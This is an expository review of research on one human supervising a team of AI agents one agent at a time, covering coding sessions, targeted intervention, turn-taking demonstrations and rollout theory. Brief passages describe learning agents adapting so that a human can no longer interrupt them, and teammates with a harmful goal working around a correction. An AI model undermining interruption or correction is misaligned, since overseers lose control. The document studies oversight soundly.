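# Overseeing a team of AI agents one agent at a time

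## One supervisor and several acting agents

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, acting and checking the results without a person directing each step. People now run such agents in groups. For example, a software developer may open three sessions of a coding agent, one to add a new feature to a web page, one to fix a bug on the server, and one to write tests. When the server session stops with a question, the other two keep changing the code while the developer reads and answers it.

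*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this scene as typical of what it calls parallel AI coding. The researchers interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation who work this way. The developers usually ran three sessions at a time, though one had given small separate tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, they spent 45% of their coding time on parallel work. Half were research interns, and the researchers invited only people with long experience of parallel sessions, so the figures describe practised users, not developers at large. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports observations of 19 experienced developers with their coding agents. It describes the developers as supervisors who set the direction, track progress and judge the output.

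### Why supervision narrows to one agent

Reading speed is the most obvious limit. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three quarters of an English word), while an average adult reads about 5. One agent therefore writes at least six times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents writing without pause would together write at least 19 times as fast. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, recalls that he doubted running agents in parallel because his own review speed was the bottleneck, but drifted into it anyway. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, writes that agents run in parallel, but all the judgement needed to steer them passes through "exactly one serial processor", the person.

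Spreading attention thinly over all the agents is a poor solution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people who must approve one step after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Those who mostly watch lose their understanding of what the system is doing, which they need when something goes wrong.

Practical limits also favor supervising one agent at a time. One method of teaching robots to work together has human experts act out the teamwork, and it needs more experts as the number of robots grows. *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to use only one person, and adds that a person who had to drive several robots at once would soon be overloaded. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu,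 Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of self-driving cars at a busy intersection. Nobody can give every car its own instructions at the same moment, because the cars have no common protocol for receiving them and because checking the safety of so many simultaneous commands is too complex.

Some displays also have the supervisor act on one agent at a time. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of the company's coding agent in which one session leads a team of others. In the default view, the user picks a teammate from a list and opens its transcript, and can then message or interrupt it. A second view shows every teammate side by side, but the user still clicks into one pane to act. Sycara and Lewis's *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* describes a similar display for simulated rescue robots, with a row of small camera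 pictures along the top, one large video feed, and one set of driving controls.

Better displays help people monitor agents more than they help people correct them. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that flags which session needs attention, and the 16 developers who tried it completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of having successfully redirected an agent improved significantly. They still went to each agent's own terminal to answer it.

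An operator can sometimes direct a whole team with one command. Sycara and Lewis mention drawing a search area on a map to direct any number of robots at once, but this works only for simple goals and for robots that can coordinate by themselves. The operator can attend to independent robots one at a time, but when robots depend on one another, correcting one creates more work with the next. For example, if two robots are pushing a box and the operator moves one of them, the box turns and the other robot needs adjusting, and then the first one does again.

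Coding agents show the same split. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that no agent would touch another's output, and one found that untangling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Overseeing agents one at a time poses little problem when their tasks really are separate, but it is hard when the right action for one agent depends on what the others do.

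The supervised agent is the one that the human is watching, correcting or controlling at a given moment. Its teammates are the other agents, which act without supervision at that moment. A turn is the period during which one agent is supervised, and a rotation schedule is the rule that sets the order and length of turns.

### Policies and rewards

Most current agents are language models running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the model receives the result, and the cycle repeats. "Plans" here means only that the model produces the kind of output a person would produce when planning. Self-driving cars and chess engines also use such loops, and much of the research on agent teams concerns small simulated robots or players of simple games.

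In all these systems, each agent follows a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A robot's policy, for example, may turn a picture of its surroundings into the next point to drive to. The policies of all the agents in a team form the joint policy, written π = (π₁, π₂, …, πₙ), with one entry per agent. A supervisor who corrects one agent changes one entry, but the quality of the result depends on all of them.

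In a cooperative team every agent receives the same team reward, a number that records how well the group did. Reinforcement learning is the method by which an agent improves its policy from such numbers, by trial. A standard version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of how much reward will follow, now and later, if the agent takes action a in situation x. After each trial it adjusts the estimate:

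new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(x, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(y, a′))

Here r is the reward the agent received, y is the situation that followed, and the last term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps discovering alternatives. When several agents learn this way in a shared environment, it is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

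*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways an agent can estimate the value of actions. An independent learner estimates the value of only its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A joint-action learner sees what every agent did and estimates the value of each combination of actions. The difference matters a good deal once a human starts changing one agent's actions.

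### Kinds of correction

A correction is any change the human makes to the supervised agent, and the word covers things that work quite differently.

In a takeover, the human acts in the agent's place. Ji and colleagues set up a game of hide-and-seek in which a team of robot seekers hunts a team of faster hiders. One person could switch between seekers, steering each for a short while. An interruption is a cruder intervention in which the human halts the agent or makes it follow a fallback rule, as when a passenger brakes a self-driving car or a developer presses Escape during a coding session. After a takeover or an interruption, the agent returns to the same policy as before, unless it has learned something from the episode.

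An added goal changes what an agent pursues, but the agent still chooses its own actions. Liu and colleagues write the desired outcome as a sum, U_tot = U_task + U_sec. The whole team works for U_task, the ordinary task, while only the chosen agent also receives U_sec, an extra goal that the human cares about. They intend this for situations where several joint policies do the task equally well, so the team reward alone can't pick out the one the human prefers.

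Retraining changes the policy itself. Ji and colleagues recorded the human's takeovers and fine-tuned the seekers' learned policy on the recordings, training it further on a small set of new examples. A few seconds of human control could therefore have a lasting effect. People usually correct a language model with a new instruction, such as telling a session to stop an import when a record fails instead of skipping the record. This changes the text the model works from but not the model itself.

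### What the teammates do in the meantime

The same correction can have different consequences depending on what the teammates are able to change.

The other agents may have fixed policies. While the human controlled one seeker in the hide-and-seek experiment, the others kept to their original rule of chasing the nearest hider in view. Agents with fixed policies can still react to what the human does. If the human's seeker drives a hider across a teammate's path, the teammate will chase it. But the teammate follows the same rule on every takeover, which makes the work easier for both the supervisor and the researcher.

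The other agents may instead keep learning. Each agent's environment then changes as its teammates' policies change, because the teammates are part of that environment. This non-stationarity undermines the usual theory of single-agent reinforcement learning, which assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, brakes from time to time, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when the car behind is close. The car behind, which nobody has interrupted, adapts to his braking by learning to follow too closely, so Adam can no longer brake when he needs to.

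Teams of language models fit neither description. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that such a model is a fixed mathematical function while it runs, yet an agent built on it works out what to do as it runs, using its goals, observations and memory. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, but the agent's behaviour changes with what it reads. In Anthropic's agent teams, each member has its own context window, the text the model can draw on, and the software automatically delivers messages between members. A correction typed to one member reaches the others only through a message or a changed file. How they interpret it depends on whether it reaches them as a clear rule, as a garbled summary, or only as a code function that no longer works the way they assumed.

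Results from one of these conditions may not hold in another. If the other seekers had been learning during the takeovers, they would have been adjusting to a teammate that was sometimes a robot and sometimes a person, and the experiment by Ji and colleagues did not test the effect of that. The proofs of El Mhamdi and colleagues assume a finite list of situations and actions, and that every agent can see the full situation. A team of coding agents meets neither condition. Agents also adapt at different speeds. A learner that works by trial and reward usually needs many rounds to change a habit, whereas a language model can change course after one message and lose the change when its session ends.

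### A game with two stable outcomes

A small game in Bertsekas's *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows why it can matter that a supervisor reaches only one agent at a time. Two agents each pick 0 or 1. The team then receives a penalty, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 0** | 1 | 2 |
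| **Agent 1 picks 1** | 2 | 0 |

The team does best when both agents pick 1, which has a cost of 0. That outcome is stable, since either agent would raise the cost to 2 by switching alone. The outcome in which both pick 0 is also stable, even though its cost is 1 in every round, because an agent that switches alone raises the cost to 2. Game theorists call an outcome where no player gains by switching alone a Nash equilibrium, and Bertsekas calls the corresponding joint policy agent-by-agent optimal. A team that has settled on one of several such outcomes has a convention, which is not guaranteed to be the best of them.

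A joint-action learner keeps four estimates, one for each cell of the table. An independent learner keeps only two, one for picking 0 and one for picking 1, and its estimate for 1 may be good or bad depending on what its teammate was doing at the time.

Researchers have drawn three lessons for a human who can correct only one agent at a time. Liu and colleagues would steer the group through one chosen agent, so that the others can coordinate around its changed behaviour. Ji and colleagues would have the human move from agent to agent as needed and the team learn from the record of those interventions. El Mhamdi and colleagues would expect the other agents to learn from the correction itself, possibly in a way that makes the next correction harder.

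## The case for steering the group through one chosen agent

Liu and colleagues propose instructing just one of the many self-driving cars at the intersection. A supervisor might tell that car to slow down or yield at a critical moment, and the cars around it could then coordinate with a neighbour whose behaviour they can predict. The researchers conclude that a team can still work well together when only one agent receives an extra goal and the others are affected by it only through that agent's behaviour. They base this on a theory of why one agent should be enough and on experiments in which small learning agents play two cooperative games.

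### Drawing who depends on whom

The theory uses multi-agent influence diagrams, which Koller and Milch introduced in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) as a compact way to write down a game. A rectangle stands for a decision, an oval for a chance event, and a diamond for a payoff. An arrow into a rectangle shows what the agent knows when it decides, and an arrow into a diamond shows what the payoff depends on.

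In their example, Alice wants a view of the ocean and considers poisoning the tree in her neighbour Bob's yard. Bob can't see what she does, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. To work out whether the poison is worth the effort, Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree. But once Bob sees the state of the tree, he can choose without knowing how Alice decides whether to poison it. In Koller and Milch's terms, Alice's decision strategically relies on Bob's, but not vice versa.

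The exact definition compares two joint policies that are identical except for the rule at one decision, D′. Another decision, D, strategically relies on D′ if some rule for D is the best available under the first joint policy and not under the second. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) still uses the definition in this form. A relevance graph leaves out everything except the decisions and has an arrow wherever one relies on another. Liu and colleagues point the arrow towards the decision that does the relying, so here it runs from Bob's decision to Alice's. (Koller and Milch draw it the other way round.)

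The two-agent game has two decisions and one shared payoff, and neither agent sees the other's pick. If agent 2 always picks 0, agent 1 does best by picking 0. If only agent 2's rule changes, so that it always picks 1, then 0 is the wrong choice for agent 1. Agent 1 therefore relies on agent 2. By the same reasoning, agent 2 relies on agent 1, so the arrows showing which agent relies on which form a cycle.

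A cycle is a problem because it gives a planner no decision to settle first. In a graph without cycles, a planner can settle the decision that relies on no other, then the decision that relies only on that one, and so on. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) explains that this procedure fails inside a cycle, since in any order some agent has to settle its rule before a rule that it depends on. A second problem is that a game may have more than one equilibrium when each agent's best response depends on the other's, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. In the two-agent game, the graph doesn't determine whether a pair of learners will end up at 0 or at 1.

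Liu and colleagues apply this to learning agents. They attribute non-stationarity to cycles in the graph, since a cycle means that agents each improving their own policy are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. One known remedy is to treat the agents in the cycle as one unit and choose their policies together. Centralised training does this by using one algorithm that sees all the agents while they learn, after which they act separately. This doesn't help a supervisor who can reach only one agent, so Liu and colleagues try to break the cycle instead.

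Koller and Milch showed how a cycle in the graph can disappear. When two agents move at the same time and each payoff depends on both moves, the arrows between them form a cycle. If the first agent's payoff stops depending on the second agent's move, only one arrow remains, so the first agent can choose its policy alone and the second can respond to it.

A bonus can have the same effect in the two-agent game. Suppose a supervisor gives only agent 1 a bonus b whenever it picks 1. If agent 2 picks 1, agent 1 prefers 1 even without the bonus. If agent 2 picks 0, agent 1 loses 1 by picking 0 and 2 − b by picking 1, so it prefers 1 if b is greater than 1. With a bonus of 1.5, agent 1 picks 1 whatever its teammate does, agent 2 does best by matching it, and the team loses nothing. With a bonus of 0.5, both picking 0 is still stable, so the team can stay there indefinitely.

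### Adding a decision before the decision

Liu and colleagues call their method pre-strategy intervention. They add a decision to the diagram just before the supervised agent's own. This pre-decision takes in what the agent observes and a signal describing the outcome the human wants, then produces guidance that the agent uses as an extra input when choosing its action. They took the idea from Hammond and colleagues, whose framework lets a researcher ask what would happen if some agents committed to a policy before the others chose theirs.

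Success means reaching the best value, u*, of U_tot, the sum of the ordinary task and the extra goal. The effect of an intervention is the change in the probability of getting there:

effect = P(U_tot = u*, with the intervention) − P(U_tot = u*, without it)

Each probability is an average over the equilibria that the team might reach, weighted by how likely the team is to reach each one. Suppose that two agents left to themselves would settle on 0 half the time and on 1 half the time, and that the supervisor wants them to settle on 1. The probability that they do is 0.5. The bonus of 1.5 raises it to 1 by ruling out the equilibrium at 0, so the effect is 0.5.

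Liu and colleagues give an example with separate payoffs. Two companies share a warehouse, and each sets its robots either to save space or to move quickly. Both companies get 9 if both save space and 5 if both choose speed. If they differ, the one that saves space gets 3 and the other gets 6. Company A therefore has a reason to save space only if it expects Company B to do the same. Guidance that adds more than 2 to the value A puts on saving space makes saving space the better choice for A whatever B does. B then gets 9 by saving space and 6 by choosing speed, so it will also save space if it acts in its own best interest.

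The paper also proves that a best intervention always exists, under a condition on how the probability can jump. The proof starts from the fact that a supervisor can always do nothing, which leaves the probability unchanged, and then applies a standard theorem that a function of this kind has a maximum. The result is weaker than it sounds because that maximum effect could be zero. If the teammates' best choices had nothing to do with the supervised agent, even the best intervention would leave them unchanged, and the theorem would still hold. The proof also doesn't address whether training will find the best intervention. A supervisor who can't tell which equilibrium the team is heading for would want to know whether a change would help in every equilibrium of the game, a more demanding question that the framework of Hammond and colleagues allows for.

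The graph Liu and colleagues draw for a guided team also doesn't fully match the reward. The graph has no cycle, but the supervised agent's reward still includes the ordinary task reward, which depends on what every agent does. Under Koller and Milch's criterion, an agent with such a payoff can still rely on its teammates' policies when they all move simultaneously. Koller and Milch add that an arrow marks only a possible dependence, which the actual payoffs may remove. In the two-agent game, a bonus of 1.5 removes the dependence, but a bonus of 0.5 doesn't.

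So whether the cycle is gone depends on how much the extra goal counts. Liu and colleagues list weights of 0.2 to 0.6 for it in their navigation game and only 0.02 to 0.035 in Hanabi. Those weights multiply rewards of different sizes, so they don't settle the question, but a Hanabi player with such a small weight on the extra goal probably still depends on its partner. The method may work simply because an agent with a steady habit is easier to learn to work with.

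### Navigation and Hanabi

In the first game, three agents move simultaneously on a flat plane and have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Liu and colleagues gave one agent an extra reward for staying close to the first landmark in its list of observations. Three agents can divide three landmarks among themselves in six ways, but only two remain if one agent always goes to the same landmark. The guidance therefore makes coordination simpler, but the other two agents still have to work out who takes which remaining landmark. In a second version, the agent got the extra reward for approaching whichever landmark was farthest from both teammates.

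The second game is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the team builds five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can tell a teammate about the teammate's cards only by using one of a limited number of hints. Discarding a card restores a hint, but the team may need the discarded card, and each colour has only one 5. Under a common convention called "5 Save", a player who sees an unhinted 5 in a teammate's hand gives a hint about it before the teammate discards it.

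Koller and Milch describe a small betting game that shows why players need conventions like this. One player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's rule for betting to work out what the bet reveals about the card. A hint in Hanabi works in much the same way.

Liu and colleagues turned the convention into a penalty of 1, which the supervised agent receives if a teammate holds an unhinted 5 and the agent gives a hint that doesn't point to it. All the agents learned together from the start, usually for 2 million steps in navigation and for 1 billion in Hanabi. Each result is the mean of five runs with different random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval. The paper plots the results as curves and has no table of final scores, so the direction of a difference is clearer than its size.

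The most useful results for a supervisor come from teams of independent learners. In navigation, guiding one agent made such a team notably better at the task, and about as good as a team with centralised training. In Hanabi, guided independent learners matched or beat the centrally trained teams. If this holds more widely, guiding one agent could replace training all of them together, as the graphs predicted.

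In the first version of navigation, the task gave the supervised agent no reason to prefer its assigned landmark, and unguided agents didn't drift towards it. The guidance still improved the team's performance. Liu and colleagues think the agent's predictable movement helped the others arrange themselves around it, an explanation that doesn't depend on any claim about cycles.

Guidance had less of an advantage over unguided teams whose agents all used one shared network, so that whatever one agent learned the others learned too. These teams often did about as well as the guided ones, both in the second version of navigation and in Hanabi with another convention, "The Chop", which fixes the card a player should discard. The guided teams used a separate network for each agent, which Liu and colleagues consider more realistic because real agents may not be able to share what they learn so directly.

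In a test that kept the extra reward but removed the pre-decision, the supervised agent still achieved its extra goal, but the team did worse at the task. The reward alone was enough to change the agent, and the pre-decision seems to have helped it keep doing its ordinary job.

Liu and colleagues also tried guiding every agent at once. With two Hanabi players, guiding both produced a team score similar to guiding one, but each guided agent followed the convention less closely than a single guided agent did. With four players, guiding one agent produced a higher score than guiding all four. The researchers suggest that agents under the same guidance duplicate or obstruct one another's efforts. But they tested only one way of guiding everyone, in which all the agents aim at the same convention. A supervisor who could give each agent a goal suited to its role might do better than either approach.

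Two earlier methods, LIIR and LAIES, also give every agent an additional reward, but only to help with the task. The team with one guided agent outperformed both at the task. However, Liu and colleagues ran LAIES without its component for collaborative effort, because that component needs to see every agent's actions.

The evidence about the teammates is weaker. Liu and colleagues treat the supervised agent's low penalties in Hanabi as strong evidence that the agents reached the equilibrium the researchers wanted. But the penalty depends only on the supervised agent's hints, so a teammate could ignore the convention without changing the penalty. A supervised agent that never gave a hint would also incur no penalty. The team's scores make that unlikely, because a pair can hardly do well at Hanabi without hints. The scores are also better evidence than the penalties that the teammate learned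 to use the hints it received.

The scores depend on which agents received the extra reward, and the paper describes this in two ways. In one appendix, only the supervised agent has the extra goal, but another describes the combined reward as guiding the learning of "the entire system". If the teammates also learned from the extra reward, the experiment doesn't isolate one agent's influence.

The guidance was also sensitive to changes after training. Liu and colleagues added noise to the players' beliefs about the cards, using "The Chop" as the convention. The guided team stayed ahead with noise of 0.2 during both training and testing. But with noise of only 0.02 during testing alone, its score was no better than that of an unguided team with a shared network, and it had no significant advantage in following the convention.

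### Putting a person in the module's place

No person took part in these experiments. A learned module supplied guidance at every step, and a short program calculated the extra reward. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) applies the same kind of graph to people interacting with AI systems, so the mathematics can include a human decision-maker. But nobody can judge a billion moves, so a supervisor would have to write the goal as a rule, as Liu and colleagues did with "5 Save", and let software apply it. That suits someone who knows in advance what the chosen agent should do differently, but it is a poor model of someone who notices a mistake, takes over for a few seconds and moves on.

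The supervisor would also have to choose which agent to guide. Liu and colleagues chose one by hand and kept to it throughout each run. In a version of the navigation game where one agent moved five times as fast as the other two, guiding a slower agent worked slightly better than guiding the fast one. They think this was because the two slower agents had the most trouble coordinating. For future work, they suggest choosing by empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. *MAGIC*, by Yu, Cong and colleagues, estimates how much agents influence one another over several steps and turns some of that influence into rewards for learning. It is meant for training agents, but a supervisor could use a similar estimate to find an agent that the others respond to.

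Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a complete or precise diagram of the interactions. That assumption is reasonable for three agents and three landmarks, but much less so for coding agents that share files, where one edit can create a dependence nobody planned. They propose learning the diagram from data, which would help only if the dependencies stayed the same long enough to be learned.

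The experiments also differ from the theory in the order of learning. The graph suggests that the supervised agent should settle its policy before the others respond. Liu and colleagues describe a training method that would follow this order, updating the supervised agent first and its teammates in the next turn, but they leave it for future work.

### When the team's own goal is wrong

Liu and colleagues require that the extra goal not conflict with the task, and the task in their experiments is always worth doing. But a supervisor may want to correct a team because it is pursuing something bad.

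The two-agent game shows how much influence one agent can have in that case. Suppose the supervisor wants both agents to pick 0, for some reason that the team reward leaves out. A bonus of more than 2 makes agent 1 pick 0 whatever its teammate does, and agent 2 then does best by picking 0 too. The team now takes a penalty of 1 when it could take none, so a correction can work against the team reward to some extent. But suppose the supervisor wants the agents to pick different numbers. Whichever number a bonus makes agent 1 pick, agent 2 will pick the same one, because it is still rewarded only through the team reward, which is always higher when the two match. No bonus for agent 1 alone can therefore make them differ.

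One corrected agent can therefore lead its teammates only to outcomes they would choose themselves, given what it does. If their goal is harmful, they will respond to the correction in whatever way serves that goal. For example, if the cars at the intersection all learn to get through as fast as possible, whatever the risk, and a supervisor makes one of them yield, the others may speed through the gap. The intersection might then be no safer, even though the corrected car would be.

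Liu and colleagues did not test a team with a harmful task or one that had already settled into a habit before the guidance began, and they did not move the guidance from one agent to another. Moving it would give the supervisor more options in the two-agent game. After making agent 1 pick 0, the supervisor could give agent 2 a bonus of more than 1 for picking 1. The agents would then make different picks, as long as agent 1 kept its own bonus.

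## The case for taking turns

A supervisor who moves between agents can achieve outcomes that no change to a single agent would. Ji and colleagues apply this idea to teaching by having one person play the different roles in a team in turn, and the robots learn from the record. In *Teaching Theory of Mind to Robots to Enhance Collaboration*, an article published by Duke University, where Ji works, Kingery (2025) compares this person to a soccer coach who gives targeted advice during a game. On this view, nobody needs to control the whole team at once, because improvements to single agents add up to a better team.

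### Forty minutes of coaching

In the simulated version of hide-and-seek, the seekers move at 5 metres a second and the hiders at 8, in a square arena 50 metres wide with five obstacles. Each seeker can see 16 metres around it and knows where its teammates are. The seekers win if they catch every hider within two minutes. Three seekers that each simply chase the nearest hider win only 36.4% of games against three hiders.

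Ji and colleagues first recorded 800 games in each of ten line-ups, from one seeker against one hider to four against four, with every seeker following the rule. They trained a neural network on these recordings. The larger part of the network, the encoder, condenses what a seeker has recently seen into a list of numbers, and a small final part turns those numbers into the next place to drive to. A person then coached ten games in each line-up, 40 minutes of play in all, by choosing a seeker and clicking where it should go. The researchers froze the encoder and trained only the final part on the coached games. Half of each batch of examples came from takeovers and half from ordinary play, so that the network wouldn't lose its basic skills while it learned new ones.

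They tried several versions of the network. The most successful had an encoder that had learned to predict the whole team's moves from what one seeker could see. The table gives the results for three seekers against three hiders.

| Seekers | Games won in simulation | Games won by real robots |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the simple rule | 36.4% | 11 of 20 |
| All copy the rule, predicting one step ahead | 12.0% | not tested |
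| All copy the rule, predicting five steps ahead | 66.4% | 9 of 20 |
| All predict five steps ahead and learn from the human data | 66.0% | not tested |
| All have the whole-team encoder and learn from the human data | 86.0% | not tested |
| One has the whole-team encoder and human data, two only predict five steps ahead | 83.1% | 16 of 20 |
| Two have the whole-team encoder and human data, one only predicts five steps ahead | 86.2% | 16 of 20 |

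The first figure's caption in the 2025 version of the paper gives the best policy's success rate in these games as 84.2%. No three-against-three entry in the results table has that value, though the three best are all within about two points of it.

Most of the improvement in simulation needed no human data. Predicting a seeker's position five steps ahead, instead of one, was enough to raise the success rate to 30 points above the rule's. Ji and colleagues think this worked because the seekers learned to anticipate where the hiders were going. In their abstract, they attribute an improvement of up to 58% to 40 minutes of human guidance. That figure appears to come from games with two seekers and one hider, where success rose from 31.6% under the rule to 89.3% for the best team. But a team that predicted five steps ahead without human data won 71.8% of those games, which accounts for 40 of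 the 58 points.

With three seekers on each side, adding human data to the five-step network made no difference when every seeker used the resulting network. The remaining 20 points came only from combining human data with the whole-team encoder. The paper gives no success rate for a team with that encoder and no human data, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The best evidence that the coaching itself helped comes from a test that varied the amount of coaching. One seeker used the whole-team encoder and learned from the human data, while its only teammate followed the rule. Compared with the five-step network, 10 minutes of coaching raised the success rate by 22.1% against one hider and 29.2% against two. The gains were 28.2% and 46.7% with 20 minutes, and 42.6% and 59.8% with 40 minutes. These must be relative gains, not percentage points, because the pair won only 56.4% of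 its games against two hiders. Going from 10 minutes to 40 raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points in each case. Only the amount of human data changed, so the encoder can't explain that increase.

Teams with a single coached seeker that had the whole-team encoder won 83.1% of their games, almost as many as teams with three such seekers. Even without that encoder, teams that mixed seekers with and without human data won about 75% of their games, while teams of only one kind won about 66%. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that one well-chosen agent can improve a team's performance. But differences between seekers may also help in themselves, since identical seekers are more likely to go after the same hider.

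The evidence from real robots is weaker. Ji and colleagues used small wheeled vehicles in an arena 5 metres wide and recorded another 45 minutes of coaching for them. The mixed teams won 16 of 20 games, five more than the rule. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. With two seekers, the mixed teams won only one more game than the rule, whether they faced one hider or two. Predicting five steps ahead, which helped a lot in simulation, gave the robots no advantage over the rule in three-against-three games. The human data may therefore have mattered more on the real robots than in simulation.

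All the learning happened after the takeovers. The seekers that learned from the human ran copies of the same network, so they all learned from a takeover of any one of them. The experiment is good evidence that a person can collect useful corrections one agent at a time, but it doesn't test what happens when one agent learns from its correction before the next agent's turn begins.

### Letting the team learn between turns

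*R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) did let the agents learn between turns. The name stands for round-robin behaviour cloning, and behaviour cloning means training a network to copy recorded actions. The demonstrator controls one agent for a whole episode while the others act on what they have learned so far, then moves on to the next agent. At regular intervals, the software retrains every agent on the actions the demonstrator took while controlling it.

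The researchers tried this on four simulated tasks for two or three agents. In one, three agents balance a package on a bar and lift it to a goal. In another, they push a package that is too heavy for any of them to move alone. A trained policy stood in for the human. For comparison, the same policy also controlled all the agents at once and showed them nearly perfect teamwork, which one person could hardly do. Taking turns worked at least as well on all four tasks, and better on some.

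Mattson and colleagues suggest that clumsy teammates help explain why a team could learn more from partial demonstrations than from complete ones. When an expert controls every agent, little goes wrong, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If an unskilled teammate pushes the package off course, the demonstrator has to show how to bring it back. The trained agents need these examples because they will make mistakes of their own. In line with this, agents taught in turns copied the demonstrator almost as accurately in new episodes as in the recorded ones, while agents taught jointly were much less accurate in new episodes.

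The comparison slightly favors turn-taking because the jointly taught team used a single network for all its agents, and joint teaching worked much better on the lifting and pushing tasks when each agent had its own. A fairer test kept the turns but postponed all learning until the demonstrations were over. Until then, the teammates either stood still or moved at random. The results were sometimes as good as the full method's, but varied widely between tasks. Turn-taking seems to work more reliably when each demonstration is a response to the team's current behavior.

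The researchers also gave demonstrations themselves, using game controllers in a simulator, and ran the resulting policies on three small robots. To demonstrate for all three robots, a person had to use two controllers at once and often attended to only one or two of the robots. The team taught in turns scored 5.9 times as high as the jointly taught team at pushing a block. It scored 3.25 times as high at driving to assigned places, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Each figure is an average over only five starting positions.

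While the robots were working, the supervisor could also choose one that looked stuck and drive it for three seconds. When each team was allowed one such intervention, the team taught in turns had a statistically significant 3.92-fold advantage in the driving task. Brief corrections helped both teams, but they helped the team taught in turns much more.

A team that only copies its teacher will rarely do better than the teacher. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) therefore use the policies taught in turns as a starting point for reinforcement learning. At each step, every agent has two possible actions, one from the policy it was taught and one from the policy it is learning. A set of networks scores every combination of these actions by estimating its future reward, and the software favours the combinations with higher scores. With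 simulated teachers, the final team outperformed its teacher on two of four tasks.

In a test, one of the researchers taught two agents to carry a ball through a narrow corridor. Only 13 of the 24 demonstration episodes reached the goal. On a scale where −200 is the worst score, the agents scored about −143 after the teaching and −88 after further learning. A few imperfect demonstrations, given to one agent at a time, were enough to get the learning started, whereas a standard algorithm without demonstrations never reached the goal.

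In the pushing task, the software did better when it could choose between the taught action and the learned action separately for each agent, with a final score of 21.3. When it had to make the same choice for every agent, it scored 15.3, about the same as after the teaching alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that the teaching in this task was often right for some agents and wrong for others in the same situation. Choosing separately made little difference in the other three tasks.

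This later learning goes well beyond what a supervisor can do one agent at a time. It happens after the human has stopped teaching, and it requires a known reward and software that observes every agent during training. The number of combinations to score also doubles with each additional agent. For larger teams, Zhang and colleagues suggest going through the agents one by one instead, a shortcut whose theory Bertsekas had already worked out.

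### Why the cost never rises

Mattson and colleagues have not proved that their rotation settles on any joint policy, let alone a good one. Bertsekas proves a result of this kind for a more idealised procedure called agent-by-agent policy iteration. It gives one agent the best policy available while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Then it does the same for the next agent, taking the first agent's new policy into account. When every agent has had its turn, the procedure starts again.

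The basic argument is short. Suppose there are two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, and write C(π₁, π₂) for the team's cost. The procedure replaces π₁ with π₁′, the best policy for agent 1 while agent 2 keeps π₂. Then it replaces π₂ with π₂′, the best policy for agent 2 now that agent 1 uses π₁′. It follows that

C(π₁′, π₂′) ≤ C(π₁′, π₂) ≤ C(π₁, π₂)

Each inequality holds because the agent whose turn it is can always keep its old policy, so no turn can increase the cost.

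Tasks with many steps need one more argument, because a choice now affects what happens later. For each possible action, Bertsekas adds the immediate cost to the cost that would follow if the whole team went back to its old policies afterwards. This estimate is pessimistic, since the team will continue with its improved policies. At the last step nothing follows, so the short argument applies directly. At the step before, the cost of what follows is no higher than estimated, so the total can't be higher than the old total either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the task.

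Going one agent at a time also requires far fewer comparisons. If each of m agents has s possible actions, there are sᵐ joint actions to compare, but taking the agents in turn requires only s comparisons for each agent, or s × m in total. Bertsekas uses the example of spiders chasing a fly on a grid, where each spider can move in four directions or stay put. Ten spiders have 5¹⁰ joint moves, nearly 10 million, but taking them in turn means comparing only 50. For a human supervisor, this reduction could make an otherwise impossible job possible. A supervisor with three agents and ten possible corrections for each would have 1,000 combinations to consider, but only 30 corrections if the agents take turns.

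Bertsekas reports that the spiders did about as well with fewer comparisons as they did when the computer compared all the joint moves. At first they headed straight for the fly, following much the same rule as the seekers in hide-and-seek. After one round of improvement, they tried to encircle it.

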